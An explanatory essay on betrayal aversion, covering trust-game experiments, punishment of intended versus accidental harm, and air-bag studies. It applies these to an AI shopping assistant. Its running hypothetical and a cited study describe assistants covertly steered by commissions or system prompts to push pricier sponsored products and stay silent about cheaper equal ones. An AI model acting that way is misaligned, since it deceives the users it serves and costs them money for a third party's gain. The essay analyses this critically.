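# Betrayal aversion and how users punish AI agents that serve someone else

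## Trust, agents and three responses to betrayal

Betrayal aversion is an unwillingness to risk betrayal that the size and likelihood of the material loss don't fully explain. A person who would accept a gamble on a random draw may turn down one with the same odds and prizes when the outcome depends on somebody else's honesty. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) reported this pattern in experiments across six countries, using a design from *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2003). Psychologists and lawyers have studied related questions, such as how harshly people punish disloyalty and what an adviser owes a client. AI assistants that recommend products have given the subject new practical relevance, because the company that runs the assistant may earn money from the sellers.

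A principal is a person who relies on an agent, which can be a person, firm or machine, to act for her. Bohnet and colleagues give the example of a customer and a salesperson, who may or may not describe a product accurately. American law defines agency more strictly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of court-made rules, agency arises only when both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. The agent then owes her loyalty in everything connected with the relationship. A salesperson normally has no such agreement with the customer, so a person can rely on someone without having any legal claim to their loyalty.

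Relying on an agent differs from taking an ordinary risk, such as losing a crop to frost, because an agent can gain from the principal's loss and usually knows things that she does not. In Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, Bohnet described imperfectly aligned incentives and unequal information as features of dealing with lawyers, doctors and politicians. The principal could check every step the agent takes, but that would remove much of the benefit of having an agent and leave little room for trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting involves allowing the other party some discretion and accepting the resulting vulnerability.

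Bohnet and colleagues add that when an agent violates her trust, the principal may suffer a betrayal cost, a loss of wellbeing on top of any lost money. This cost seems to depend on what she knows. *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion* describes a laboratory experiment on the option of not finding out about a betrayal. Someone who never learns why she overpaid still loses the money, but she may avoid the emotional part of the loss.

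Philosophers make a related distinction between trust and mere reliance. People rely on alarm clocks, and a broken clock disappoints them without betraying them. Annette Baier wrote in 1986 that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most later writers for dropping "let down" from this list. The term is worth keeping because a well-meaning agent who does a poor job lets the principal down without betraying her.

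Betrayal here means harm or disregard by a trusted agent that puts another interest before the principal's, which excludes error and bad luck. Everyday usage is looser. Lalot analysed more than 900 personal accounts of betrayal from three countries. She starts from a 1998 definition, "a voluntary violation of mutually known pivotal expectations", which also includes sexual infidelity and active harm.

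### The headphones

A shopper asks an AI assistant to find her a pair of headphones. Two pairs match in every respect she cares about, but one costs $100 and the other $140. The assistant recommends the $140 pair without mentioning the cheaper one, and she buys it.

This could have happened in several ways. A random glitch may have shuffled the product list before it reached the assistant and put the more expensive pair on top. The assistant may be bad at the task, unable to compare two specification sheets and treating a high price as a sign of good sound. Or the maker of the $140 pair may pay the assistant's provider a commission on each sale, and the provider may have set the assistant to favour that pair without anyone telling the shopper. She loses $40 in each case. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of conflicts of interest, opens with nearly the same problem,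 in which a sponsored product costs more than an otherwise equal one.

Organisational psychologists would call poor skill a competence violation and the hidden commission an integrity violation. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) defines competence-based trust as the perception that someone has the skills a job requires, and integrity-based trust as the perception that they hold to principles one finds acceptable. A competence violation is a lapse that people attribute to lack of skill, and an integrity violation is one they attribute to dishonesty or a conflicting interest. In the paper's experiment, participants watched a job interview in which a recruiter confronted an accountant with an allegation from a previous job. The allegation always concerned a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Some participants heard that the accountant had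 not known the tax rules, and others that the accountant had understated the gains on purpose.

By these definitions, misjudging specification sheets is a competence violation, and the hidden commission is an integrity violation. The glitch is neither, unless it keeps happening and the provider fails to fix it.

Integrity violations and betrayals overlap, but they are not the same. The accountant who deliberately understated a client's gains was dishonest towards the tax authority but may have been loyal to the client, whose tax bill would, if anything, have been lower as a result. So a finding about integrity violations in general does not necessarily apply to betrayal.

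A failure of competence can also become a failure of loyalty. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) discusses developers who tune assistants to user satisfaction scores, which imperfectly measure what is good for users. Lange treats this as a failure of competence until the developer knows about the fault and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. In the headphones example, suppose the provider discovers that its assistant mistakes price for quality, notices that sales revenue has gone up, and does nothing. The provider is now putting its own interest first, even though the program hasn't changed.

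### Reluctance, punishment and a changed forecast

People can respond to possible or actual betrayal in three ways that are easily confused. They may withhold trust beforehand, punish the agent afterwards, or expect the agent to behave worse in future.

Only reluctance beforehand, when nobody has yet betrayed the user and there is nobody to punish, is betrayal aversion in the strict sense. Suppose that asking the assistant saves the shopper time worth $10 to her, and that she puts the chance of overpaying by $40 at one in ten. Her expected loss is $4, so asking is worthwhile. If she cared only about money, the cause of the overpayment would not matter. Now suppose that a hidden commission is the only possible cause, and let *b* be the betrayal cost in dollars. The expected loss becomes 0.1 × (40 + *b*), which exceeds $10 when *b* exceeds $60. A shopper with a *b* of $70 would therefore accept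 a one-in-ten chance of overpaying because of a glitch, but refuse the same chance of overpaying because of a hidden commission.

She could just as well refuse because she is pessimistic about the odds. If she believes that hidden commissions distort more than a quarter of recommendations, her expected loss exceeds $10 even when *b* is zero. An observer who sees only her refusal cannot tell which explanation is right. To isolate betrayal aversion, a researcher has to hold the odds fixed and vary only the source of the risk, as the trust-game experiments set out to do.

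Consumers may even give up safety to avoid the risk of betrayal. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff ran five studies of people's tendency to choose safety products that protect them less overall to avoid a very small chance that the product itself will harm them. The tendency weakened when participants chose for someone else, which fits the idea that betrayal causes emotional harm to the person betrayed.

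Users can punish a betrayal even if they were not reluctant to trust beforehand. Imagine a shopper who never thought about commissions, bought the $140 pair, and learned about the arrangement from a news story a year later. The provider has since closed the assistant for good and left the business, but she still spends an evening writing to the consumer authority in the hope of a fine. She wants the provider punished for what it did. The complaint cannot protect her from a service that no longer exists, and how she expects the provider to behave is irrelevant.

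According to Bohnet and colleagues, participants in an earlier survey by Koehler and Gershoff imposed larger hypothetical punishments for intentional betrayals than for accidental failures with the same consequences. This is evidence about how people judge an offence that has already happened. It does not show whether the same people would have refused to trust in the first place, or would have given up their own money or time to punish.

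A user can lower her estimate of an agent's future conduct without feeling dread or anger. Another shopper hears about the commission and isn't upset. She concludes that the assistant's product advice leans towards whoever pays, so she checks prices elsewhere from then on, but she still asks it for recipes. She would also lower her estimate if the assistant were unskilled, but she would then expect poor comparisons rather than a consistent bias towards paying sellers. If the cause were a random glitch that the provider had repaired, she would have little reason to lower her estimate.

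Kim and colleagues explain why one dishonest act can change such estimates so much. People tend to assume that an honest person is honest in every situation, while a dishonest person will behave honestly when it pays. They therefore take one theft as proof that someone is a thief, and give little weight to years of good behaviour afterwards. When they judge skill, they give more weight to success, because a single home run shows that a batter can hit one, while any batter can strike out. This argument is about human character, and it is less clear how it should apply to software. If a provider deletes the rule that favoured the $140 pair, the program will stop applying it, but the people who wrote the rule may still work for the provider.

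In a pilot study for the same paper, 71 undergraduates rated the accountant before and after hearing the unproven allegation. Their ratings of both competence and integrity fell sharply, even though none of them had lost anything or had a grievance to settle. An accusation of ignorance also lowered perceived integrity, and an accusation of dishonesty lowered perceived competence. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the video stopped after the allegation, leaving viewers to wonder what else might come out. A shopper who knows only that she overpaid is in much the same position, and she may suspect a commission when the cause was bad software.

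Outside the laboratory, a single act often fits all three responses. A shopper who cancels her subscription after reading about the commission may want to hurt the provider's revenue, or may expect more bad advice. She may also accept that the odds are now good but still be unwilling to risk a second betrayal. Convincing proof, say from an outside audit, that commissions now affect only one recommendation in a thousand could help separate these motives. It should bring her back if she left because she expected more bad advice, but it would not lessen a wish to punish. If she is averse to betrayal, it would help only to the extent that she finds a one-in-a-thousand chance small enough.

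Refunding the $40 is a different remedy. Bohnet argued in *Harvard Magazine* that damages will not satisfy people who are truly averse to betrayal, because they care about the betrayal itself and damages compensate only for the material loss.

### Advertisements, commissions and instructions

Assistants can serve someone other than the user in several ways, and not all of them are disloyal. The mildest is a labelled advertisement beside the answer. If the maker of the $140 pair pays for a marked box under the assistant's reply, the shopper can see who paid for it and discount it. ChatGPT's advertisements follow this pattern, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). If the answer above the box is the same as it would have been without the advertisement, the arrangement arguably breaks no expectation of loyalty. However, she cannot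 tell from the label whether the answer was affected, and a provider that depends on advertising revenue has a constant incentive to please advertisers. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends a clearer separation, in which merchants run a separate sales agent that is open about its commercial role.

Whether a disclosed commission betrays the shopper depends largely on what the assistant discloses. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with work for the principal unless the principal consents. In obtaining consent, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and reveal every material fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. A line in the terms of service saying that the provider "may earn a commission" seems inadequate by this standard, because it discloses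 the provider's interest but not the equal pair for $40 less. If the assistant mentions both the commission and the cheaper pair and the shopper still picks the more expensive one, she has little reason to feel betrayed.

A hidden commission is the clearest breach if the shopper was entitled to loyalty. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) concerns car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders without fully disclosing them, or without disclosing them at all. The court held that the dealers owed the customers no duty of single-minded loyalty, because they were plainly trying to sell cars and did not give up that aim by offering to find suitable finance. One customer, Mr Johnson, still won under a consumer credit statute, which shows that a secret commission can be unfair even without a duty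 of loyalty. The commission on his loan was 55% of the total charge for credit, and the paperwork gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders, when one lender had a right of first refusal.

Lange argues that an AI assistant is close to a trustee, unlike the car dealer, and places the duty on the developer rather than the machine. On this view, a developer that designs an assistant to be attentive and to present itself as acting for the user has undertaken to act in the user's interest, even if the terms of service deny it. The argument covers extended use, and Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and given personal details easily qualifies. The argument is much weaker for a one-off question to a chatbot on a headphone shop's own website, where the commercial interest is as plain as the dealer's. For the general-purpose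 assistant, Lange's view seems the stronger one, because nothing in the conversation would alert the shopper to a commission. But a shopper can feel betrayed even where a court would find no duty, and experiments measure that feeling and the conduct that follows from it.

Lange also holds that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even when it does no harm. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. By the same reasoning, a provider that lets a secret commission influence its ranking is at fault even when the sponsored headphones are the best buy. The shopper has lost no money, but she has received advice she could not safely rely on.

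The tilt can also come from an instruction. Providers and the businesses that build on their models usually give an assistant a system prompt, a set of directions it receives before the conversation starts and that users do not normally see. Wu and colleagues created their conflict of interest by using a system prompt to ask a flight-booking assistant to prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. A provider could also favour its own brand of headphones without any outside payment.

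Most instructions of this kind are harmless. In the February 2025 version of its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI ranked instructions from the platform and developers above those from users, but also told its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. A shop may reasonably confine its assistant to the goods it stocks, as customers expect. But an instruction to prefer certain brands breaks an expectation of loyalty when the user believes she is getting an impartial comparison. It can do so even if it doesn't change which product comes first. The conflicts that Wu and colleagues list include flowery descriptions of the sponsored product and silence about its flaws.

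## Punishing intended harm more than equal accidental harm, 1995 to 2011

A glitch and a hidden commission would each cost the headphone shopper $40. Economists have made a similar comparison in the laboratory by having either a person or a random device determine how much money a player receives, then giving the player a chance to retaliate.

### The same loss from a person and from dice

An early experiment of this kind used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so a responder can give up a small offer to punish the proposer. Blount's *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995) compared offers from people with offers from a random device that generated the various splits with the same probabilities. Responders accepted unequal splits more often when the device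 had produced them.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, found two weaknesses in this design. Participants who faced human offers had to decide both as proposer and as responder before they knew which role would earn them money, so they had already considered the proposer's point of view, unlike participants who faced the device. In one condition, the experimenters also wrote the offers themselves while participants were meant to believe that other people had made them, and some participants may have realized this.

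Falk and colleagues ran their own experiment in Zurich in 1998 with 112 students. Each student played once, with one partner. Both players started with 12 points, worth one Swiss franc each. Player A could take up to 6 points from player B or give B up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. B could then send A points as a reward or spend points to punish A, who lost three points for each one B spent. B could not earn anything by doing either, because the game then ended.

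In one treatment, A chose the move. In the other, an experimenter went to B's desk and rolled two ten-sided dice to determine A's move. The odds matched the choices people had made in an earlier run of the game, so A had a 7% chance of taking all 6 points and a 24% chance of giving 6. Players in the B role saw these percentages in both treatments. Otherwise, they might have punished A after a bad roll because they thought the dice were unfair.

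Before learning A's move, each B decided how to respond to every possible one. When A chose to take 6 points, B's response cut A's earnings by 8.09 points on average. When the dice took the same 6 points, the average cut was 1.43. The median B gave up 3 points to reduce A's earnings by 9 when A chose, and did nothing when the dice decided. When A was in charge, 55% of Bs punished taking fairly consistently, compared with 22% when the dice decided. Rewards followed the same pattern.

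These results are hard to explain if people care only about how the money ends up, because the payoffs were the same whether A or the dice chose the move. People also don't seem to care only about intentions, because some players still punished A for a bad roll. On average, each point that A gave or took changed B's response by about 1.2 points when A chose the move and by 0.3 points when the dice did, though the second figure was only weakly significant. Falk and colleagues mention that the experiment may exaggerate the importance of intentions, because someone planning a response in advance may not foresee how angry a bad roll would make her.

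People also judge intentions by what else the other person could have done. In an earlier experiment that Falk and colleagues describe, the proposer could keep 8 points and give the responder 2, or choose one alternative split. Responders rejected the same 8–2 split 44% of the time when the alternative was 5–5, but only 9% of the time when it was 10–0. By the same logic, a recommendation of $140 headphones should look worse to the shopper if an equally good pair cost $100 than if the only other choice cost $180.

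The experiments show that people will pay to punish deliberate unkindness, but most will not pay to punish someone for bad luck. However, this is not punishment for betrayal, because the players were strangers who had promised each other nothing, and B never decided to rely on A.

### Punishing accidents

A had no control over the Zurich dice, but a real agent usually has some control over the outcome. A clumsy adviser did not mean to lose the client's money, but could perhaps have been more careful. Falk and colleagues expected people to punish incompetence that comes from laziness as they punish unkindness, and to punish less when the agent could not have done better, but their experiment did not test this.

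Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) begin *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* with two imaginary brothers who each fire a gun at a rival. One shoots to kill and misses, while the other means only to scare his rival but hits him in the heart. In Massachusetts, the first brother could expect roughly five to ten years in prison and the second a mandatory life sentence, although the first had the worse intention.

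In their game, Player 1 split $10 with Player 2 by rolling one of three dice. The selfish die gave Player 1 all the money on a roll of 1 to 4, split it evenly on a 5, and gave everything to Player 2 on a 6. A second die usually split the money evenly, and a third usually gave it all to Player 2. Player 1's choice of die therefore revealed which split they wanted, but any die could produce any of the three splits. Player 2 could then add or subtract up to $9 from Player 1's earnings.

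The outcome mattered more than the intention. Player 2's response was $4.29 harsher on average after a selfish outcome than after an even split, and $1.47 harsher after the choice of the selfish die than after the choice of the fair one. Of the 30 people who played Player 2, 14 reacted to both the die and the outcome, 11 only to the outcome, and none only to the die. The other five awarded $9 in every case.

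In a second group, Player 1 had to roll a die that was equally likely to produce each split, and a selfish outcome made Player 2's response $2.17 harsher. People seem to subtract about this much simply because they dislike the unequal result. The remaining $2.12 of the outcome effect appeared only when Player 1 had some control. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people hold others responsible for bad results they could partly control, even unintended ones. In the Zurich study, the dice removed A's control as well as A's intention, so some of the difference between 8.09 and 1.43 points may be due to control.

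The money in this game was real, but punishing was free, whereas in Zurich it cost the punisher money. The experimenters also carried out Player 2's decision in only one game in ten. People may be less careful about whom they punish when punishing is free, and five participants always awarded $9, which suggests that some didn't take the decision very seriously. It would be useful to repeat the trembling-hand game and charge people for punishing. Still, the charge would have to change behaviour a great deal to make the outcome irrelevant to their decisions.

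Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing accidents can teach careless people to take more care, provided they have some control. It also guards against people who pretend a deliberate harm was an accident. Neither reason applied in a single anonymous game where nobody could lie, so the players may have been following habits from ordinary life. The second reason would apply to the headphone shopper, who cannot easily check a provider's claim that an expensive recommendation was a glitch.

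*To Punish or to Leave* describes a later version of the game with two dice, in which some responders could punish or reward the person who rolled, while others could decide whether to keep that person as a partner for another round. The researchers predicted that punishment would depend on both intention and outcome, but that the choice of partner would depend on intention alone, because intentions predict future conduct better than an unlucky roll does. If that is right, a shopper who believed the glitch story might still want compensation or an apology, but would have less reason to leave.

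### Guards and air bags

In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005), Koehler and Gershoff discuss experiments they published in 2003, which come closer to testing betrayal. In some of these experiments, people assigned punishments for bad acts, and they punished the same act more harshly when the offender had a duty to protect the victim. Since the act was the same, intention alone cannot explain the difference.

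Greater harm might explain some of the harsher punishment, though. Koehler and Gershoff give the example of a security guard who robs the store he is supposed to protect. The store loses its goods, as it would to any other thief, but the victims may also trust other guards less and feel that the social order is less secure. Someone who wants punishment to match the total harm could therefore give the guard a longer sentence without feeling any special anger about the betrayal. The punishments were also hypothetical, and participants did not have to pay for the sentences they chose.

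Participants in the 2003 experiments also considered products that can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. They chose between two equally priced cars with different air bags. With air bag A, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. With air bag B, that chance was 1%, with an additional 0.01% chance that the bag itself would kill the driver as it inflated. Only 32.6% of participants chose B.

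Over 10,000 serious crashes, the expected deaths would be:

| | Killed by the crash | Killed by the air bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air bag A | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Air bag B | 100 | 1 | 101 |

Choosing A prevents one death from the air bag but allows 100 more deaths from the crash, nearly doubling a driver's risk of dying from 1.01% to 2%. Participants could compare the risks, since people preferred the smaller one when the choice was simply between 2% and 1.01%, with no mention of an air bag that kills. Most people also avoided the safer product in similar choices about vaccines and smoke alarms.

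If people weigh only the two kinds of death, choosing air bag A implies a very strong aversion to betrayal. Let an ordinary crash death count as 1 and a death caused by the air bag count as *k*. The expected harm is then 0.02 with A and 0.01 + 0.0001*k* with B, so A is the better choice only if *k* is greater than 100. A person who chose A on these grounds would have to regard being killed by the air bag as more than 100 times as bad as being killed by the crash. A single choice gives only this lower bound. Trust games can measure the aversion more finely, because players state the lowest odds at which they would take the risk.

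Participants may have had other reasons to choose A. They may have thought that a bag known to kill some drivers was badly made, and that its true risk was higher than the stated figure. An air bag also has no interests of its own to put before the driver's, so it can betray someone only in a loose sense. If people do react to it as a betrayal, a product may provoke that reaction simply because it was supposed to protect them. These choices were also hypothetical.

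In five studies published in 2011, Koehler and Gershoff tested whether emotion explains this behaviour. In each study, a different factor made people more willing to choose the safer product.

The first study changed the betrayal from an action, such as an air bag killing the driver by exploding, to an omission, such as an air bag failing to inflate and so not preventing the driver's death. People minded the betrayal less when it was an omission. This suggests that part of the original effect may be a more general dislike of harm caused by action, which also makes some parents wary of vaccinating their children.

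Positive imagery reduced the aversion in the second study, and a visual display of the risks reduced it in the third. The display helped even though participants in the 2003 control condition had already shown that they could compare the numbers. Perhaps a picture makes it easier to keep in mind how small 0.01% is while thinking about an exploding air bag.

The fourth was the study in which people chose for someone else, and the fifth compared people with different thinking styles. According to ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds*, participants who scored higher on a test of intuitive thinking were the most likely to avoid the safer products. Unlike the other four factors, thinking style was a trait participants already had. This result is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect, because intuitive thinkers may differ from other people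 in many other ways.

### Is it a mistake to avoid the safer air bag?

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2005 that people make a mistake when they apply a moral rule about betrayal to safety products. The rule is "Punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust." In Sunstein's view, it works well for babysitters and security guards, who can respond to punishment and who reveal something about their character when they steal. But an air bag is just a product, so people should choose the one with the lowest total risk, and they put themselves in greater danger when they apply the rule instead.

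Koehler and Gershoff replied that total risk is not the only thing that matters. They would word the rule as "Avoid and punish betrayals of trust", and they agree that it works well for people. They argue that a betrayal by a safety product can also do harm beyond any death it causes. When an air bag kills a driver who would otherwise have survived, the driver's family and friends may stop trusting car makers and safety agencies, and may feel more vulnerable in general. One of the 2003 studies linked people's negative emotions about an exploding air bag to a sense that the social order had broken down. Koehler and Gershoff accept that avoiding betrayal is not worth every sacrifice, but they deny that being willing to make some sacrifice shows that people have made a mistake.

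Sunstein answered that only a perfectly altruistic driver would accept a greater risk of death to protect other people's trust in car makers, and the participants seem unlikely to have been that altruistic. He also said that the argument is circular. An exploding air bag damages trust so badly only because people are averse to betrayal, so the damage cannot justify the aversion.

The first answer is convincing, but the second proves less than it seems to. Fear of flying may be unjustified, but a nervous passenger still has a miserable flight, so it can be sensible for her to pay more for a train. Similarly, if a driver would feel uneasy every time she got into a car with air bag B, that unease would make her worse off, whether or not it was justified.

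The emotional harm would have to be substantial, however. Most of the emotional harm from a betrayal normally comes afterwards, but a driver killed by her air bag does not live to feel betrayed, so hers must come beforehand, as dread. Suppose she has a 1% chance of a serious crash while she owns the car. Choosing air bag A over B then raises her chance of dying by about one in 10,000. If she would normally pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size, A is the better choice only if she would pay more than $1,000 to avoid the dread of driving with B. Some people may well feel that much dread, and the idea is much less outlandish than one kind of death being 100 times worse than another. It is harder to believe that two thirds of drivers feel it, especially as most people rarely think about their air bags after buying a car.

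Another objection in the same debate was that the moral rule fits the case too loosely to be what people are using. For example, patients accept anaesthesia even though it could kill them during an operation meant to save them. Sunstein acknowledged that an aversion to risky safety products might reflect taste rather than moral judgement. He proposed a test in which people would choose safety devices for friends or relatives, and expected them to choose much as they did for themselves.

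The aversion was weaker in the fourth of the 2011 studies, which used a version of this test. A moral rule against rewarding betrayal should apply just as much when somebody else will be driving the car, so this result counts somewhat against Sunstein's explanation and in favour of an emotional one. An emotional explanation does not make the choice a good one. If a cheerful image or a clearer chart is enough to make someone prefer the safer air bag, her original preference was probably not a considered judgement about which kind of death is worse. And if dread is the real harm, calming people down would remove it without exposing them to a greater risk of dying in a crash.

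## Measuring the price of betrayal in trust games, 2004 to 2008

Unlike the air-bag studies, the trust-game experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser used real money, and players stated exactly what odds they would need to rely on a stranger. If people want better odds from a stranger than from a random draw with the same prizes, the difference measures how much they mind the risk of betrayal.

### Three games with the same payoffs

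Other researchers had already compared people's willingness to trust with their willingness to gamble, with mixed results. Their gambles typically had different prizes from the trust decision and involved no second person. Someone who gambled but refused to trust might therefore have been reacting to the prizes or to the thought of a stranger gaining.

In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game, a principal and an agent sit in the same room but never learn who their partner is. The principal can take a sure payoff of 10 points ($10) each, or let the agent decide the payoffs. The agent can then honour her trust, which gives them 15 points each, or betray it, which gives the agent 22 and her 8. Trusting always raises the pair's total from 20 points to 30, but a betrayal leaves the principal $2 worse off than the sure payoff. The words "trust" and "betrayal" never appear in the instructions, which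 refer only to "Person Y" and to options 1 and 2.

The risky dictator game has the same payoffs as the trust game, but a random draw replaces the second player's decision, so that player only receives the money. A one-person lottery has no second player.

| | Trust game | Risky dictator game | One-person lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payoff (principal, second player) | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10 |
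| Good outcome | 15, 15 | 15, 15 | 15 |
| Bad outcome | 8, 22 | 8, 22 | 8 |
| What settles the outcome | The second player's choice | A random draw | A random draw |

The trust game and the risky dictator game have identical payoffs, so any difference between them should come from having a person decide the outcome in the trust game. For example, a principal who hates earning 8 points while a stranger earns 22 faces that possibility in both games.

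The difference between the risky dictator game and the one-person lottery shows how much people care about the other player's earnings. It can be positive or negative, because a generous principal will like that her gamble always helps the other player, but one who dislikes falling behind will be put off by the 8–22 split.

The one-person lottery also measures ordinary risk aversion. The gamble pays $10 on average, the same as the sure payoff, when 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 10, where *p* is the probability of the good outcome. Solving for *p* gives 2/7, or about 0.29. A person who cared only about her average winnings would gamble whenever *p* was above 2/7, while a risk-averse person would require a higher probability.

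### Asking for the lowest acceptable odds

A principal could also refuse to trust because she was pessimistic about strangers, so the researchers asked each principal for her minimum acceptable probability (MAP). In the trust game, this was the smallest share of trustworthy agents at which she would give up her sure $10.

While the principals wrote down their MAPs, each agent wrote down which option he would take if the principal trusted him. The experimenters then announced the share of agents who had chosen to honour trust. If that share was at least as high as a principal's MAP, the experimenters treated her as having trusted, and her own agent's written choice determined the payoffs. If it was lower, both players got $10. The agents did not know that principals were stating MAPs, so they had no reason to honour trust just to raise the share.

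Nine of the 31 agents (29%) honoured trust, and the experimenters used the same odds in the other two games. They sealed the figure in an envelope and taped it to the blackboard before anyone answered. Players knew the figure was already fixed, but not where it came from. For each player with a MAP of 0.29 or lower, the experimenters drew one marble from a bowl of 29 white and 71 black marbles.

Unlike someone haggling over a price, a player gains nothing by exaggerating, because her answer cannot change the odds. It only determines whether she takes the gamble at those odds. Suppose she is indifferent at 0.50. If she writes 0.70 and the share is 0.60, she gets the sure $10 even though she would rather have trusted. If she writes 0.30 and the share is 0.40, she relies on an agent at odds she finds too low. Writing 0.50 avoids both mistakes. Bohnet and Zeckhauser compare this to asking a customer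 the most she would pay for something, on the understanding that she will buy it at the market price if that is lower.

The argument assumes that her judgment of each possible share doesn't depend on the other possible shares. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, requires this, but many people don't behave that way, as Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) point out in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*. Also, reporting her true cutoff is strictly better than misreporting it only if she thinks the share could fall close to it. Otherwise, a slightly wrong answer would leave her no worse off.

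When the assumptions hold, her opinion of strangers should not affect her answer. An optimist and a pessimist with the same tastes should both write 0.50, even though they disagree about whether the actual share will reach it. The method's main attraction is that it separates a reluctance to risk betrayal from a low forecast of other people's honesty. The separation may be imperfect in practice, because *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* reports that people state lower MAPs when they face worse prospects, although in theory their prospects should make no difference.

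The question is also hard to understand. In each session, one to three principals failed a quiz on the rules at the first attempt, and the experimenters corrected their mistakes before going on. Quercia (2016), in *Eliciting and measuring betrayal aversion using the BDM mechanism*, tested a version designed to be clearer. According to the online appendix, players filled in a table with one row for every possible number of trustworthy people out of 20, and decided in each row whether they would trust. Only the row with the true number counted, so they had no reason to answer dishonestly in any row. This version substantially reduced mistakes, but the average gap between the trust game and the game of chance was no different. Confusion is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

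### From odds to a betrayal cost

In the original experiment, in the Boston area, the average MAP was 0.37 in the one-person lottery, 0.32 in the risky dictator game and 0.54 in the trust game. The first two figures were not significantly different, so concern for the other player's earnings seems to have made little difference overall. The 22-point gap between the trust game and the risky dictator game was significant. The most common answer was 0.29, almost exactly the fair odds, in both games of chance and 0.75 in the trust game. Since only 29% of agents were trustworthy, at least half of the principals in the trust game kept their sure $10.

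Bohnet and colleagues give a formula that relates such a gap to the betrayal cost, *b*. Suppose the principal gets a utility of 1 from the good outcome, 0 from the bad outcome when chance produces it, and *s*, somewhere between the two, from the sure payoff. In the risky dictator game, a gamble with probability *p* of the good outcome is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. She is indifferent between the gamble and the sure payoff when *p* = *s*, so *s* is her MAP when chance decides.

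In the trust game, the bad outcome also brings the betrayal cost, so its utility is −*b*. At her MAP, the gamble must again be worth exactly as much as the sure payoff:

MAP × 1 + (1 − MAP) × (−*b*) = *s*

Solving this for the MAP gives:

MAP = (*s* + *b*) / (1 + *b*)

If *b* is zero, she wants the same odds from a person as from chance. As *b* grows, her MAP approaches 1, and she will trust only someone who is almost certain to be honest. Solving for *b* gives *b* = (MAP − *s*) / (1 − MAP), where MAP is from the trust game.

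Bohnet and colleagues later pooled the Boston results with those from five other countries. In their simplest regression, the average MAP was 0.402 when chance decided and 0.147 higher, or 0.549, when a person did. Putting these figures into the formula gives *b* = 0.147 / 0.451, or about 0.33. A betrayal therefore lowers the principal's utility by about a third of the difference between the good and bad outcomes, on top of the effect of the lost money. Compared with the sure payoff, getting 8 points lowers her utility by 0.40 if the cause is bad luck and by 0.73 if it is betrayal, so the same $2 loss is about 80% worse when it comes from betrayal.

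The aversion can also be expressed in dollars. At odds of 0.402, the gamble pays $10.81 on average, and at 0.549 it pays $11.84. Players therefore required an average gain of 81 cents to accept a random draw, and another $1.03 to rely on a person.

These amounts are modest compared with the air-bag choices, which seemed to imply that one kind of death was more than 100 times as bad as another. In the trust games, falling from the good outcome to the bad one is only about 1.33 times as bad when a person causes it as when chance does. People may feel very differently about death than about a few dollars, but the contrast makes it more likely that many air-bag participants weren't weighing the two kinds of death at all.

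For the headphone shopper, a similar ratio would put the betrayal cost of a $40 overpayment at about $13. With a one-in-ten chance of a hidden commission, her expected loss would be about $5.30. If the assistant's help were worth $10 to her, she would still ask it. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that a ratio measured on a $7 difference between prizes applies to larger purchases.

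The true betrayal cost may be higher than 0.33, because some people enjoy having their trust honoured, which makes trusting more attractive. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this an honour reward, and the games measure only the net effect of the two. If the reward added 0.1 to the utility of the good outcome, *b* would have to be about 0.45 to produce the same gap.

The formula also describes one person's choices, whereas 0.402 and 0.549 are averages across different people. Suppose two principals both have an *s* of 0.40, and their MAPs in the trust game are 0.40 and 0.70. Their *b* values are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, but applying the formula to their average MAP of 0.55 gives a *b* of only 0.33. The value from the regression is a convenient summary of the gap, but it may not be the average betrayal cost or that of a typical player.

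The researchers could not calculate *b* for each player because each played only one game. In pilot studies, people who played several games had tended to stick close to their first answer. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) later used a similar pair of games to get both answers from each of 56 students. About 45% wanted better odds from a person than from chance, 23% wanted the same odds from both, and 32% wanted better odds from chance. The average gap was only about 4 points, but it was 24 points among those who wanted better odds from a person. Some of this variation may come from careless answering, but it suggests that a moderate average can hide both strong betrayal aversion and its opposite.

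### Six countries

The five additional countries were Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. Bohnet and colleagues chose them because they differ in religion, culture and political system, and because, by the researchers' estimate, more than 90% of experiments use American or Western European participants. Including the original Boston players, the study had 833 participants. The researchers scaled the prizes to the local hourly wage of a student research assistant to keep the stakes similar across countries.

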